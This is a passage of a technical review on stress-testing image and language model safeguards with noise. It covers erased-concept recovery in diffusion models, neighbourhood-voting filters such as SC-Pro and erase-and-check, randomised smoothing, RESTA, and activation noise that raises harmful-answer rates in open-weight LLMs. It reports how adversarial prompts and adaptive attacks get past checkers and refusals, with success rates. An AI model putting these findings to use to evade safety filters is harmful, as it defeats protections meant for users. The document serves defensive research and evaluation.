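At η = 1.85, the excess is about 1.57σ². The fresh noise pushes the generator onto paths it would not otherwise take, but it also makes the latents noisier than those the network was trained on. A starting latent that is too long causes a similar problem. Lu and colleagues found that pictures became too noisy when η was above 1.85.

The researchers combined six values of η, from 1.0 to 1.85, with four slightly different multipliers for the fresh noise. This gave 24 pictures per prompt, and they used CLIP to select the one closest to the erased concept. When that concept was an object, they used an image classifier to check whether it was present. The table compares the results with those for an ordinary prompt and two optimisation methods. Textual inversion learns an embedding for the erased concept from 100 pictures of it, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial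 prompt. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that the erasure method was supposed to leave intact.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Noise probe | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
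| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

The noise probe needs no gradients but recovered more than UnlearnDiffAtk for four of the seven methods. Textual inversion recovered far more for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. STEREO and gradient ascent resisted all three probes best, but they did the most damage to unrelated concepts. In one example, the noise probe recovered an erased church where UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion had both failed.

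Some of the probe's success may come from having 24 attempts. With ESD-x, an ordinary prompt produced the erased concept 3.6% of the time. If every picture had this chance independently, 24 ordinary pictures from new seeds would include at least one success in 59% of cases, almost twice the probe's 30.7%. The real figure would be lower if the successes came from only a few concepts, and CLIP might not pick the right picture. The study has no control with 24 ordinary pictures, so the effect of the extra noise is uncertain. For UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, two standard samplers that also add noise recovered the concept in 13.0% to 20.6% of cases. Lu and colleagues don't state whether these samplers also had 24 attempts.

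They also sketch a proof that, if the generator keeps traces of the concept, noise during denoising gives the concept a nonzero chance of reappearing. The proof does not establish how many attempts a tester needs, because that chance could be as small as one in a trillion.

In another probe, the original generator carries out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the version with the concept erased completes the picture. With STEREO, the concept reappeared in 21.2% of these pictures, compared with 1.1% under the noise probe. This again shows how much the choice of direction matters, since the original generator's partial picture evidently takes the latent to places that random noise rarely reaches.

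Neither probe involves a safety filter, and the added noise is not confined to a fixed radius around an original picture. Because CLIP selects the best of 24 attempts, the percentages don't measure how often the generator produces unsafe images. They do help in deciding whether a filter still has to recognise a concept that the generator supposedly can no longer produce.

### Changes to the prompt embedding

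Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether a single direction in the prompt embedding carries the unsafe content. They defined the "unsafe direction" as the difference between the average embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones. Then they removed it from the embeddings of the 256 prompts and again generated pictures from 16 seeds. As a control, they removed a random direction of matched size.

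| Change to the embedding | Unsafe rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 15.58% ± 1.11 |
| Unsafe direction removed | 16.82% ± 1.15 |
| Random direction removed | 15.43% ± 1.11 |

Removing the unsafe direction did not make the generator safer. If we treat the pictures in each row as independent, the effect lies between a fall of 0.4 percentage points and a rise of 2.8, so the apparent increase may be chance. The length of a direction vector doesn't affect what a projection removes from an embedding, so the comparison with the control is fair only if both removals changed the embeddings by similar amounts. The paper's short description doesn't show whether they did.

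The intervals are also too narrow for conclusions about other prompts, because they were calculated as if the 16 pictures of a prompt were independent. The split into 57%, 40% and 2% implies an interval of at least ±2.5 percentage points for the average over prompts of this kind. The comparison between rows is less affected, since all three used the same prompts and seeds.

The text encoder affects safety. The generator had an unsafe rate of 9.6% when trained with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP modified to suppress unsafe meanings, and 14.7% when trained with ordinary CLIP. But no single direction seems to be responsible.

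Park, Lee and Shim (2026) suggest a reason in *Keep It CALM*. They embedded 30 short terms from each of seven unsafe categories with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and compared the main directions in which each category varies. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap between two unsafe categories was 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless topics and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Violence and self-harm, for example, may have little more in common in this space than two unrelated subjects, and a direction averaged over all the categories may fit none of them well. PRX-1.2B uses a different encoder, so this is only a possible explanation for the result above.

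### Harmless terms near unsafe ones

Park and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones, such as "mountain" and "chair". It correctly classified 94.5% of the unsafe terms held out of training. They then tested it on harmless terms from topics close to unsafe ones, including combat sports, historical conflict, action films and medical emergencies. It misclassified 27.0% of these as unsafe, compared with 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms. The combat-sports list includes "boxing", "punch" and "ring", so this kind of error could affect a request for a picture of two boxers.

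The classifier was a diagnostic tool, and a deployed filter might do better. The classifier's harmless training examples were all ordinary terms, whereas a developer could include boxing and surgery. Full prompts also give a filter more context than a term such as "bleeding" on its own.

A high false-positive rate shows that many terms fall on the wrong side of the boundary, but not whether they are close enough for noise to change their classification. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so the flat-boundary formula applies, with 768 dimensions for the embedding. If the noise is 10% as long as the embedding, its component perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.36% of the embedding's length. A thousand draws will probably produce a flip only if the boundary is within about 1% of that length. The classifier could therefore wrongly label "boxing" unsafe and give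 every sampled neighbour the same label, and a tester who looked only at the flip rate would miss the mistake.

Removing unsafe meaning from embeddings can also affect harmless terms that lie close to unsafe ones. When Park and colleagues projected out the main directions of all the unsafe terms together, harmless terms from nearby topics changed more than ordinary terms did, and removing more directions made the damage worse. A system that edits embeddings before generation may therefore alter a picture of a boxing match even if it never blocks the request.

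### Seed, trajectory and embedding compared

The experiments differ in what they vary, and none measures the unsafe rate, the miss rate and the flip rate together.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Prompt and generator | Unsafe rate over the whole prior |
| Noise during denoising | Prompt and generator with the erased concept | Whether the concept appears in the chosen picture out of 24 |
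| One direction of the prompt embedding | Prompts and seeds | Change in the unsafe rate |
| Term given to a linear classifier | Text encoder and classifier | False-positive rate on harmless terms |
| Old safety checker on or off | Generator | Miss rate, if the pictures before filtering are the same |

No published experiment appears to have added noise of a fixed radius to prompt embeddings and reported how often a deployed filter's decision flipped. Hu and colleagues came closest by rotating or lengthening embeddings within a fixed limit, but they did not test a separate filter. Access is one practical obstacle, because normally only the operator of a closed product can alter its embeddings. Outsiders would need an open-weight generator and a copy of the filter.

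## Filters that judge several neighbours at once

An operator who controls both the generator and the filter can build neighbourhood sampling into the filter. For each request, the filter generates several neighbours, classifies each picture, and combines the classifications into one decision to block or pass. How well this works depends on the rule for combining the classifications and on how often neighbours of the same item receive the same classification.

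### Any flag, a majority or an average

The strictest rule blocks a request if the filter flags any of its neighbours. A majority rule blocks only if the filter flags more than half of them. An averaging rule blocks if the neighbours' average score exceeds a threshold, so it requires the filter's scores rather than just its verdicts.

In an invented example, a filter flags pictures that score above zero. Of 20 neighbours, 19 score −0.05 and one scores 0.5. The any-flag rule blocks the request because of that one picture. The majority-vote and averaging rules pass it, since only one picture is flagged and the average score is about −0.02. If that picture had scored 1.0, the average would have been just above zero and the averaging rule would have blocked the request too. An average can therefore depend on a single extreme score, which a majority vote counts as just one flag.

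Suppose the filter flags 2% of a benign item's neighbours and 30% of an unsafe item's, and judges 20 independent neighbours of each. The chance that the benign item gets no flags is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the any-flag rule blocks it 33% of the time. The chance for the unsafe item is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%, so the rule blocks it 99.9% of the time. A majority rule, which requires 11 flags, almost never blocks the benign item, but it blocks the unsafe one only 1.7% of the time, far less often than a single verdict would.

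A majority vote amplifies the filter's usual decision. If the filter flagged 70% of the unsafe item's neighbours, the vote would raise the block rate to 95%. This helps when the filter makes occasional errors, but it makes the filter even less likely to block unsafe items that it usually misses.

The operator can also require a number of flags between one and a majority. Requiring three flags out of 20 blocks the benign item 0.7% of the time and the unsafe one 96.5% of the time. Averaging the scores can do better still, because it uses each score's distance from the threshold. If both items' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the operator sets the threshold for the average midway between the two means, averaging blocks the benign item 0.03% of the time and the unsafe one 99.97% of the time. But it would block the unsafe item only about 1% of the time if the threshold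 were left at zero.

Flag rates vary among real benign items. A harmless request close to unsafe ones, such as a picture of two boxers, might have a rate of 10% rather than 2%, and the any-flag rule would then block it 88% of the time.

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) apply the any-flag rule to a prompt filter. Their procedure, erase-and-check, defends against tokens added to a harmful prompt to hide it from the filter. For additions at the end, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a set maximum, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the added text is no longer than the maximum, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the procedure blocks the prompt whenever the filter would have blocked the original.

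The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts. It was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with a fine-tuned DistilBERT. When the procedure checked only for text added at the end of a prompt, at least 97% of safe prompts still passed. When the added text can be anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to check more versions, any of which could be falsely flagged, so Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster. DistilBERT still passed more than 98% of safe prompts, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts.

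Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of the adversarial prompts, even though the sample would include the original prompt only about 30% of the time, so removing part of the added text must often be enough. But sampling loses the guarantee, which depends on checking every version. That is impossible in a continuous latent space, where there is no finite list of neighbours.

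### Correlated verdicts

The example with 20 draws assumes that every benign item has a flag rate of 2% and every unsafe item a rate of 30%. An operator usually knows only the average rates over many items. The average for unsafe items would also be 30% if the filter flagged every neighbour of 30% of them and no neighbour of the rest. All three rules would then block exactly 30% of the unsafe items, however many neighbours the filter judged.

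Verdicts on neighbours of the same item are correlated here because flag rates differ between items. The noise is drawn independently for each neighbour, but a flag on one still makes a flag on the next more likely. The table compares equal flag rates with rates that vary between items according to a beta distribution, set so that the verdicts on two neighbours of the same item have a correlation of 0.5.

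| Rule | Benign blocked, equal rates | Unsafe blocked, equal rates | Benign blocked, correlation 0.5 | Unsafe blocked, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Any flag in 20 | 33% | 99.9% | 7% | 69% |
| At least 3 flags | 0.7% | 96.5% | 4.2% | 53% |
| At least 11 flags | almost 0% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 26% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts, the any-flag rule misses almost a third of the unsafe items instead of one in a thousand. The rule that requires three flags loses most of its advantage in both misses and false alarms. By the formula for effective sample size, the 20 verdicts are equivalent to only about 1.9 independent ones.

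Strong correlation is plausible in latent space, where a flat boundary would leave most neighbourhoods either almost entirely flagged or almost entirely passed.

Panels of language models that judge the same item have a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how short texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent votes.

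*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that this reduction applies even when all ten agree. In both studies, different models judged the same item. A filter that judges several neighbours uses the same model each time, so its errors may be even more strongly correlated.

### SC-Pro

In *SC-Pro*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of sampling to defend image generators. (They are a different team from the Park and colleagues who studied unsafe terms in CLIP embeddings.) *SC-Pro* reports that adversarial inputs which get an unsafe picture past Stable Diffusion's checker often stop working after a small change to the prompt embedding or the starting latent. If so, checking the neighbours of such an input should reveal that it is adversarial.

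SC-Pro generates 16 pictures per request, one from the original input and 15 from neighbours. In its spherical version, each neighbour differs from the original by noise with a fixed length of 0.15 × √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the perturbed array. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this length is 19.2 for the starting latent and 36.5 for the prompt embedding. A safety checker judges all 16 pictures, and SC-Pro blocks the request if the share judged safe is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 15/16, SC-Pro blocks the request if the checker flags any picture (the any-flag rule). With a threshold of 8/16, it blocks the request if the checker flags at least half of them.

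A circular version takes its neighbours from a circle that passes through the original and lies in a randomly chosen plane. Their distances from the original vary, with the farthest two circle radii away. Adjacent points are only 0.39 radii apart, so the verdicts on them are likely to be more strongly correlated than those on spherical neighbours.

The main experiments used 200 prompts from each of four sources: clean captions, human-written sexual prompts from the I2P benchmark, and adversarial prompts from two automated attacks, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion. The table shows the share of requests blocked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, first by the checker alone and then by the checker with spherical noise added to the prompt embedding. MHSC and Q16 are other image classifiers.

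| Checker | Clean | SneakyPrompt | I2P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.3% → 11.3% | 32.7% → 81.3% | 51.3% → 87.7% | 69.7% → 97.2% |
| MHSC | 1.2% → 2.5% | 37.0% → 61.3% | 49.2% → 75.5% | 80.5% → 93.7% |
| Q16 | 8.5% → 14.0% | 27.3% → 46.8% | 16.2% → 25.5% | 17.8% → 35.7% |

With the Stable Diffusion checker, SC-Pro blocked most of the attacks that had previously passed, but it also blocked more than eight times as many clean requests as before. Park and colleagues chose thresholds that let at least 85% of clean requests pass, so the three checkers have different false-positive rates and the table can't be used to rank them. If they chose the thresholds on the test prompts, the results also somewhat overstate SC-Pro's performance.

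It is not entirely clear what the false-positive rate measures. The paper's appendix describes the clean prompts as captions with a score above 0.99 for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, which would mean they are not clean. The Stable Diffusion checker passed 98.7% of the resulting pictures, so that description is probably wrong. The detection rates have a different weakness, because they count every blocked adversarial request as a success and every passed one as a failure, whether or not its picture was unsafe.

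With the Stable Diffusion checker, adding noise to the starting latent blocked fewer SneakyPrompt requests (69.5%) than adding noise to the embedding, but it also blocked fewer clean requests (7.5%). With the other two checkers, neither method was consistently better. Adding noise to the finished picture takes much less computation, because the generator runs only once, but it blocked only 63% of the SneakyPrompt requests.

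In a smaller test on image editing, the best versions let five of 61 attacked inputs pass. The circular version was often better than the spherical one in this test, although the spherical version had a slight advantage with text prompts. The prompt embedding has 59,136 dimensions, and 15 neighbours cover practically none of that space, which weakens Park and colleagues' suggestion that the embedding has few enough dimensions for spherical noise to explore it effectively.

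A more likely reason for SC-Pro's success is that many adversarial inputs only just pass the checker. If the boundary is flat and about 0.25 from the latent, there is a 50% chance that at least one of 15 neighbours at radius 19.2 is flagged. An attack that stops as soon as its picture passes would often end up that close. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for an input farther from the boundary.

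Park and colleagues tested this with SneakyPrompt. Optimising the attack against the spherical version of SC-Pro raised the share of requests that got past it from 18.3% to 59.8%. They conclude that the defence remains effective, partly because finding 200 such prompts took seven days on one graphics processor. But it offers limited protection against someone willing to spend that time.

The defence is also slow. Judging one request took 65.27 seconds on a V100, an older graphics processor. A variant called SC-Pro-o generates the test pictures with a distilled model, which imitates the original but needs only one denoising step. This cut the time to 2.48 seconds, a 26-fold reduction rather than the 30-fold one stated in the paper. With the Stable Diffusion checker, SC-Pro-o blocked 67.5% of the SneakyPrompt requests but only 45.2% of the I2P requests, less than the 51.3% that the checker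 blocked on its own. The distilled model's pictures are evidently not always a good guide to what the original generator will produce.

### Deriving a certified radius

With enough samples, a majority vote can come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the class that the original assigns to most noisy copies of the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the smoothed classifier's verdict can't change within a certain radius of the input, which depends on the share of copies that agree.

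Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the latent, and the original filter passes a share *p* of the noisy copies, where *p* is above one half. If someone then shifts the latent by a vector of length *s*, what is the smallest share of the new noisy copies that can pass?

1. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Points farther along the direction of the shift become more likely, and points on the other side less likely.
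2. The filter blocked a share 1 − *p* of the original cloud. The new share is highest if the blocked points are where the shift raises their probability most, which means that they fill everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best possible statistical test, implies that no other arrangement is worse.
3. By the earlier calculation for a flat boundary, this one must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original latent, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.
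4. The shift reduces that distance by *s*. At least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/σ) of the new copies therefore passes.
5. This share is above one half as long as *s* is smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

For σ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the certified radius *R* is about 0.23. In Stable Diffusion's latent space, each noise vector is about 12.8 long, or 55 times the certified radius. The guarantee therefore covers only latents much closer to the original than those the filter samples.

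The proof assumes nothing about the generator or the filter apart from the share *p*, but it does depend on the kind of noise. SC-Pro's spherical noise gives no such guarantee, because its neighbours lie exactly on a sphere. If the latent shifts, the new sphere shares almost no points with the old one, so a filter could in principle pass every neighbour on the old sphere and block every neighbour on the new one. Gaussian noise avoids this because the distributions of neighbours before and after the shift overlap.

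### Why the original filter isn't covered

The certified radius applies to the majority verdict. The original filter may still give a different verdict on a latent 0.01 away, because a single latent has no effect on the share *p*. If the filter fails on 1% of the noisy copies, *p* is 0.99 and the radius is 0.23, but some of those failures could be very close to the original latent. An operator who certifies the smoothed filter but deploys the original one has no guarantee. The two filters give the same verdicts only in special cases, such as when the original filter's boundary is flat.

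A verdict that is guaranteed to be stable can still be wrong. If the original filter misses an unsafe picture and 99% of its noisy copies, the smoothed filter will reliably miss it too. A guaranteed radius in latent space also doesn't protect against a change in the prompt.

Estimating *p* also takes many draws. The operator has to use a lower confidence bound, which stays below 1 even if every draw gets the same verdict. The table gives the largest radius the operator can certify with 99.9% confidence in this best case, for σ = 0.1.

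| Draws with the same verdict | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.38 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 draws per picture, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. They also trained the original classifier on noisy pictures, since a classifier trained without noise may do badly on them. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the photographs and certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. The noise vectors had a length of about 97.

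The smoothed classifier often needs only 100 draws to make a prediction without a radius, but it abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000. A safety filter has to either block or pass every item, so the operator needs a rule for abstentions.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a model that answers questions about pictures. They added noise to the picture, had a second model judge each answer as harmful or harmless, and took a majority vote. On average, the certified radius with 100 draws of noise was about half the radius with 10,000 draws. On four A100 processors, 100 draws took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 draws took 38 seconds.

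Seferis and colleagues account for the judge's mistakes. If the judge mislabels the same share *e* of harmful and of harmless answers, and labels a share *q* of all answers harmless, the true share of harmless answers is (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). When *q* is above one half, this is at least as large as *q*, so ignoring the errors is cautious. That conclusion fails if the judge errs mainly in one direction. Suppose only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of those correctly but also calls 30% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 58% of the answers harmless, and the vote certifies a model that mostly gives harmful answers.

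*SmoothGuard* (2025) also adds Gaussian noise to the inputs of such models, but groups similar answers before combining them. It reports the best balance between robustness and usefulness at noise levels of 0.1 to 0.2.

### RESTA and voting on each word

Voting can also happen while a language model generates an answer. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) proposes RESTA, a method that aims to make the model's own refusals more reliable without using a separate filter.

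RESTA converts the user's prompt into token embeddings and makes ten noisy copies, leaving the operator's instructions unchanged. The model predicts the next token of the answer for each copy. RESTA adds the most common prediction to all ten copies, then repeats this vote for the next token. After 20 tokens, the model finishes the answer from the original embeddings without further votes. Stopping early saves computation, and it works because a model that starts by refusing usually continues to refuse.

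Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on two older models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, with three published collections of 82 to 100 adversarial prompts. They compared it with SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority side. A larger language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. AlpacaEval measures how often another model prefers the tested model's answers over a fixed set of reference answers, and IFEval measures how often the tested model follows instructions that a program can check.

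| Model and attack collection | Defence | Attacks that succeed | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24% |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
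| Vicuna, RS | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47% |
| | RESTA | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama 2, RS | None | 69% | 51% | 38.3% |
| | RESTA | 0% | 48.9% | 36.8% |

RESTA preserved much more of Vicuna's usefulness than SmoothLLM, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. Against GCG with σ = 0.8, the AlpacaEval score fell by only 6%, while the IFEval score fell by a third. The GCG prompts were also the easiest to stop by other means, since a filter for unnatural-looking text rejected all of them and less than 1% of the harmless prompts. The results for PAIR and RS are more informative. Between 30% and 50% of those attacks on Vicuna still succeeded.

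The method can use several kinds of noise. Isotropic noise cut the success rate of the GCG attacks on Vicuna from close to 94% to 0% as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Noise that only stretched or shrank each token's embedding had a similar effect as σ rose from 0.2 to 1.2. Most of the difference between these σ ranges comes from how σ enters the formulas. Each of Vicuna's token embeddings has 5,120 numbers, so isotropic noise with σ = 0.04 has a length of about 2.9, while stretching noise has a typical length of about σ itself. The two ranges overlap when measured by length.

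Hase and colleagues tested RESTA with attack prompts from an existing collection, so nobody had optimised them against RESTA. SC-Pro also stopped most ordinary SneakyPrompt requests, but fewer than half of those optimised against SC-Pro.

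## Noise in language models and its effect on refusals

A language model passes the prompt's token embeddings through a stack of layers and produces the answer one token at a time. It has no starting latent, so a tester can instead add noise to the token embeddings or to the hidden activations, the arrays of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

Testers can keep noise on the embeddings fixed for a whole answer, but they usually redraw noise on the activations for every token. An answer of 100 tokens then involves 100 draws in each perturbed layer, so it doesn't correspond to a single point at a fixed radius. The effects of these draws accumulate because each token depends on the ones before it.

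Most experiments that add noise to language models have no separate filter. They test the model's own refusals, so the noise affects the safeguard and the generator at once. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or safe. This gives an unsafe rate, the share of answers judged harmful, but not a miss rate, the share of harmful answers that a filter fails to catch. A filter on the finished text might still block the harmful answers.

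### Noise in every layer

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added independent Gaussian noise to the activations of every layer at every step. They gave small open-weight models, all far less capable than current ones, harmful instructions that models usually refuse, and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label the answers. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each activation value, and the last column gives the highest average over 12 random seeds.

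| Model | σ tested | Harmful without noise | Harmful with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.10–0.20 | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.02–0.08 | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.90–1.00 | 2% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0050–0.0075 | 2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0070–0.0095 | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0020–0.0035 | 12% | 26% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.002–0.010 | 30% | 35% |

The rate rose by about 30 percentage points in both Llama models, slightly more than the "up to 27%" in the paper's abstract. The σ values can't be used to rank the models because activation scales differ between models, so the same σ may be large in one and negligible in another.

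Shahani and Scheutz also chose each model's noise range by its results, looking for values of σ that changed the score significantly but left the text readable. The significance tests therefore add little evidence, and the highest rates depend on where the range ended. The increase itself is still hard to dismiss, because every seed gave a rate of harmful output between 21% and 40% at the highest σ for Llama 3.1.

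As with one picture per prompt, these averages don't show whether a few prompts nearly always fail or many fail occasionally.

Qwen2.5 7B was an exception. As the noise grew, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty answers. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness embedded its refusals more deeply. But they began each search with single trials at noise levels a factor of ten apart, and Llama 3.1 went from 2% to 31% harmful answers between σ = 0.007 and σ = 0.0095. They could have missed a similarly narrow range of noise in which Qwen2.5 gives harmful answers.

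They also claim that reasoning remains largely intact under noise. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B, retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on 15 competition maths problems. It solved four without noise and an average of 0.8 over five runs at σ = 0.008. At that noise level, the harmful rate of the ordinary Llama 3.1 had risen only to 9%. The answers kept their overall structure, and most of the errors were in the arithmetic. On this evidence, however, noise damages mathematical accuracy at least as early as it damages refusals.

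In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on school maths for different lengths of time and with different numbers of examples. Under strong noise, all the versions scored similarly. From this they infer that deeper safety training would give no extra protection either, but they didn't test refusals in these models.

### Noise in one layer

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, perturbed one layer at a time. They also measured how much the noise affects an answer before the verdict changes. Their probe is the negative log-likelihood of the model's original answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

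*L*(*x*, *y*) = −Σ log π(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each token *yₜ* after the prompt and the preceding tokens. The tester computes *L* with and without noise. Suppose a three-token refusal has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives *L* = 0.43. If noise lowers them to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, *L* rises to 1.56. The model may still refuse, but the refusal is less likely.

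The probe gives information even when no verdict has flipped, as do a filter's score and the token scores that Wu and Hilton used to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs. However, a rise in *L* only shows that the original wording has become less likely. The model may be about to comply, refuse in other words or produce nonsense. *L* also tends to be larger for longer answers because it is a sum.

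The noise that Gu and colleagues add to an activation *h* is exactly as long as *h* itself, although they describe their perturbations as small. They draw a Gaussian vector and rescale it to have the same mean and standard deviation as *h*. The squared length of an array of *d* numbers is *d* × (mean² + standard deviation²), so the two lengths must be equal. If the mean is close to zero, the noise is almost perpendicular to *h* and turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

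The experiment tested 12 models on 100 harmful prompts, with one draw of noise for each prompt and layer. The table gives the results for two models trained to refuse. The last column is for perturbations of the same length as the noise, but in a direction chosen with gradients.

| Model | Harmful answer at one or more layers | Harmful answers at the worst layer | Worst layer, directed |
|---|---|---|---|
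| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 45% | 74% |

The first column, the paper's main measure, gives every prompt many chances to fail. If each of Llama 3.1's 32 layers had an independent 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, 97% of prompts would fail at one or more layers. Failures overlap between layers, so the true average per layer is probably higher than 10%, but it can still be far below 96%. The worst-layer rate is easier to interpret, although for Llama 3.1 it was 56% and 65% with two other seeds.

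The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test answers. If it wrongly called 5% of safe answers harmful, independently at each of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, 76% of prompts would appear to fail at least once even if the model never complied.

Still, such errors alone do not easily explain a worst-layer rate of 45%, which comes from the same Qwen2.5 model for which Shahani and Scheutz found no harmful range. The model's apparent resistance may be limited to noise in all layers at once, which can ruin the text before the model stops refusing. That weakens the case for reinforcement learning as the explanation for that resistance.

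### Training against the noise

Gu and colleagues then used noise to make refusals more stable. They collected 4,862 cases in which noise had turned a safe answer into a harmful one, and used 60% of them for training. Their method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, adds fresh noise at the layer where each refusal failed and trains the model to give its original safe answer.

After 20 training steps, they blended the new weights with the old:

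final weights = λ × trained weights + (1 − λ) × original weights

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original. The results below are for the held-out cases.

| Model | λ | Harmful at the worst layer | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% |
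| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% |

The method helped least when λ was 0.1, because nine-tenths of each weight then came from the original model. The comparison has no control trained on the same safe answers without noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the noise.

Qwen2.5's rate fell from 63% to 16% on the harmful prompts of another benchmark, HEx-PHI. However, the benchmark results are hard to interpret because they include a rate of 45% for the original Llama 3.1 on AdvBench, while Gu and colleagues report an extremely low rate for that model without noise on other AdvBench prompts. Either the benchmark runs included noise or the judge mislabelled many refusals.

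### When the answer is nonsense

Strong noise can make a model produce repeated words or random characters, and the measured rate of harmful answers then depends on how the tester classifies such output. Shahani and Scheutz warn that Llama Guard 2 may misclassify incoherent text as harmful, although they limited the noise and checked answers by hand. Gu and colleagues instructed their judge to count harmless nonsense as safe. The first study may therefore overestimate the harmful rate, and the second may underestimate it.

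The following counts are invented. A tester collects 100 answers to harmful prompts at each of two noise levels.

| | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 40 | 10 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 10 |
| Nonsense | 40 | 80 |
| **Harmful rate, nonsense counted as safe** | 20% | 10% |
| **Harmful rate, nonsense discarded** | 33% | 50% |
| **Harmful rate, nonsense counted as harmful** | 60% | 90% |

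If nonsense counts as safe, the model seems to become more robust as the noise grows, even though it refuses less often and most of its answers are useless. A model that produced only nonsense would get a perfect score. Nonsense answers may explain why Qwen2's harmful rate fell from 26% to 19% at the highest σ in the tests by Shahani and Scheutz.

Discarding the nonsense answers avoids this problem but reduces the denominator from 100 to 60 and then to 20. With ten harmful answers out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 27% to 73%. The remaining answers also come only from prompts that still produced coherent text under noise, and those prompts may not be typical. If testers publish all three counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

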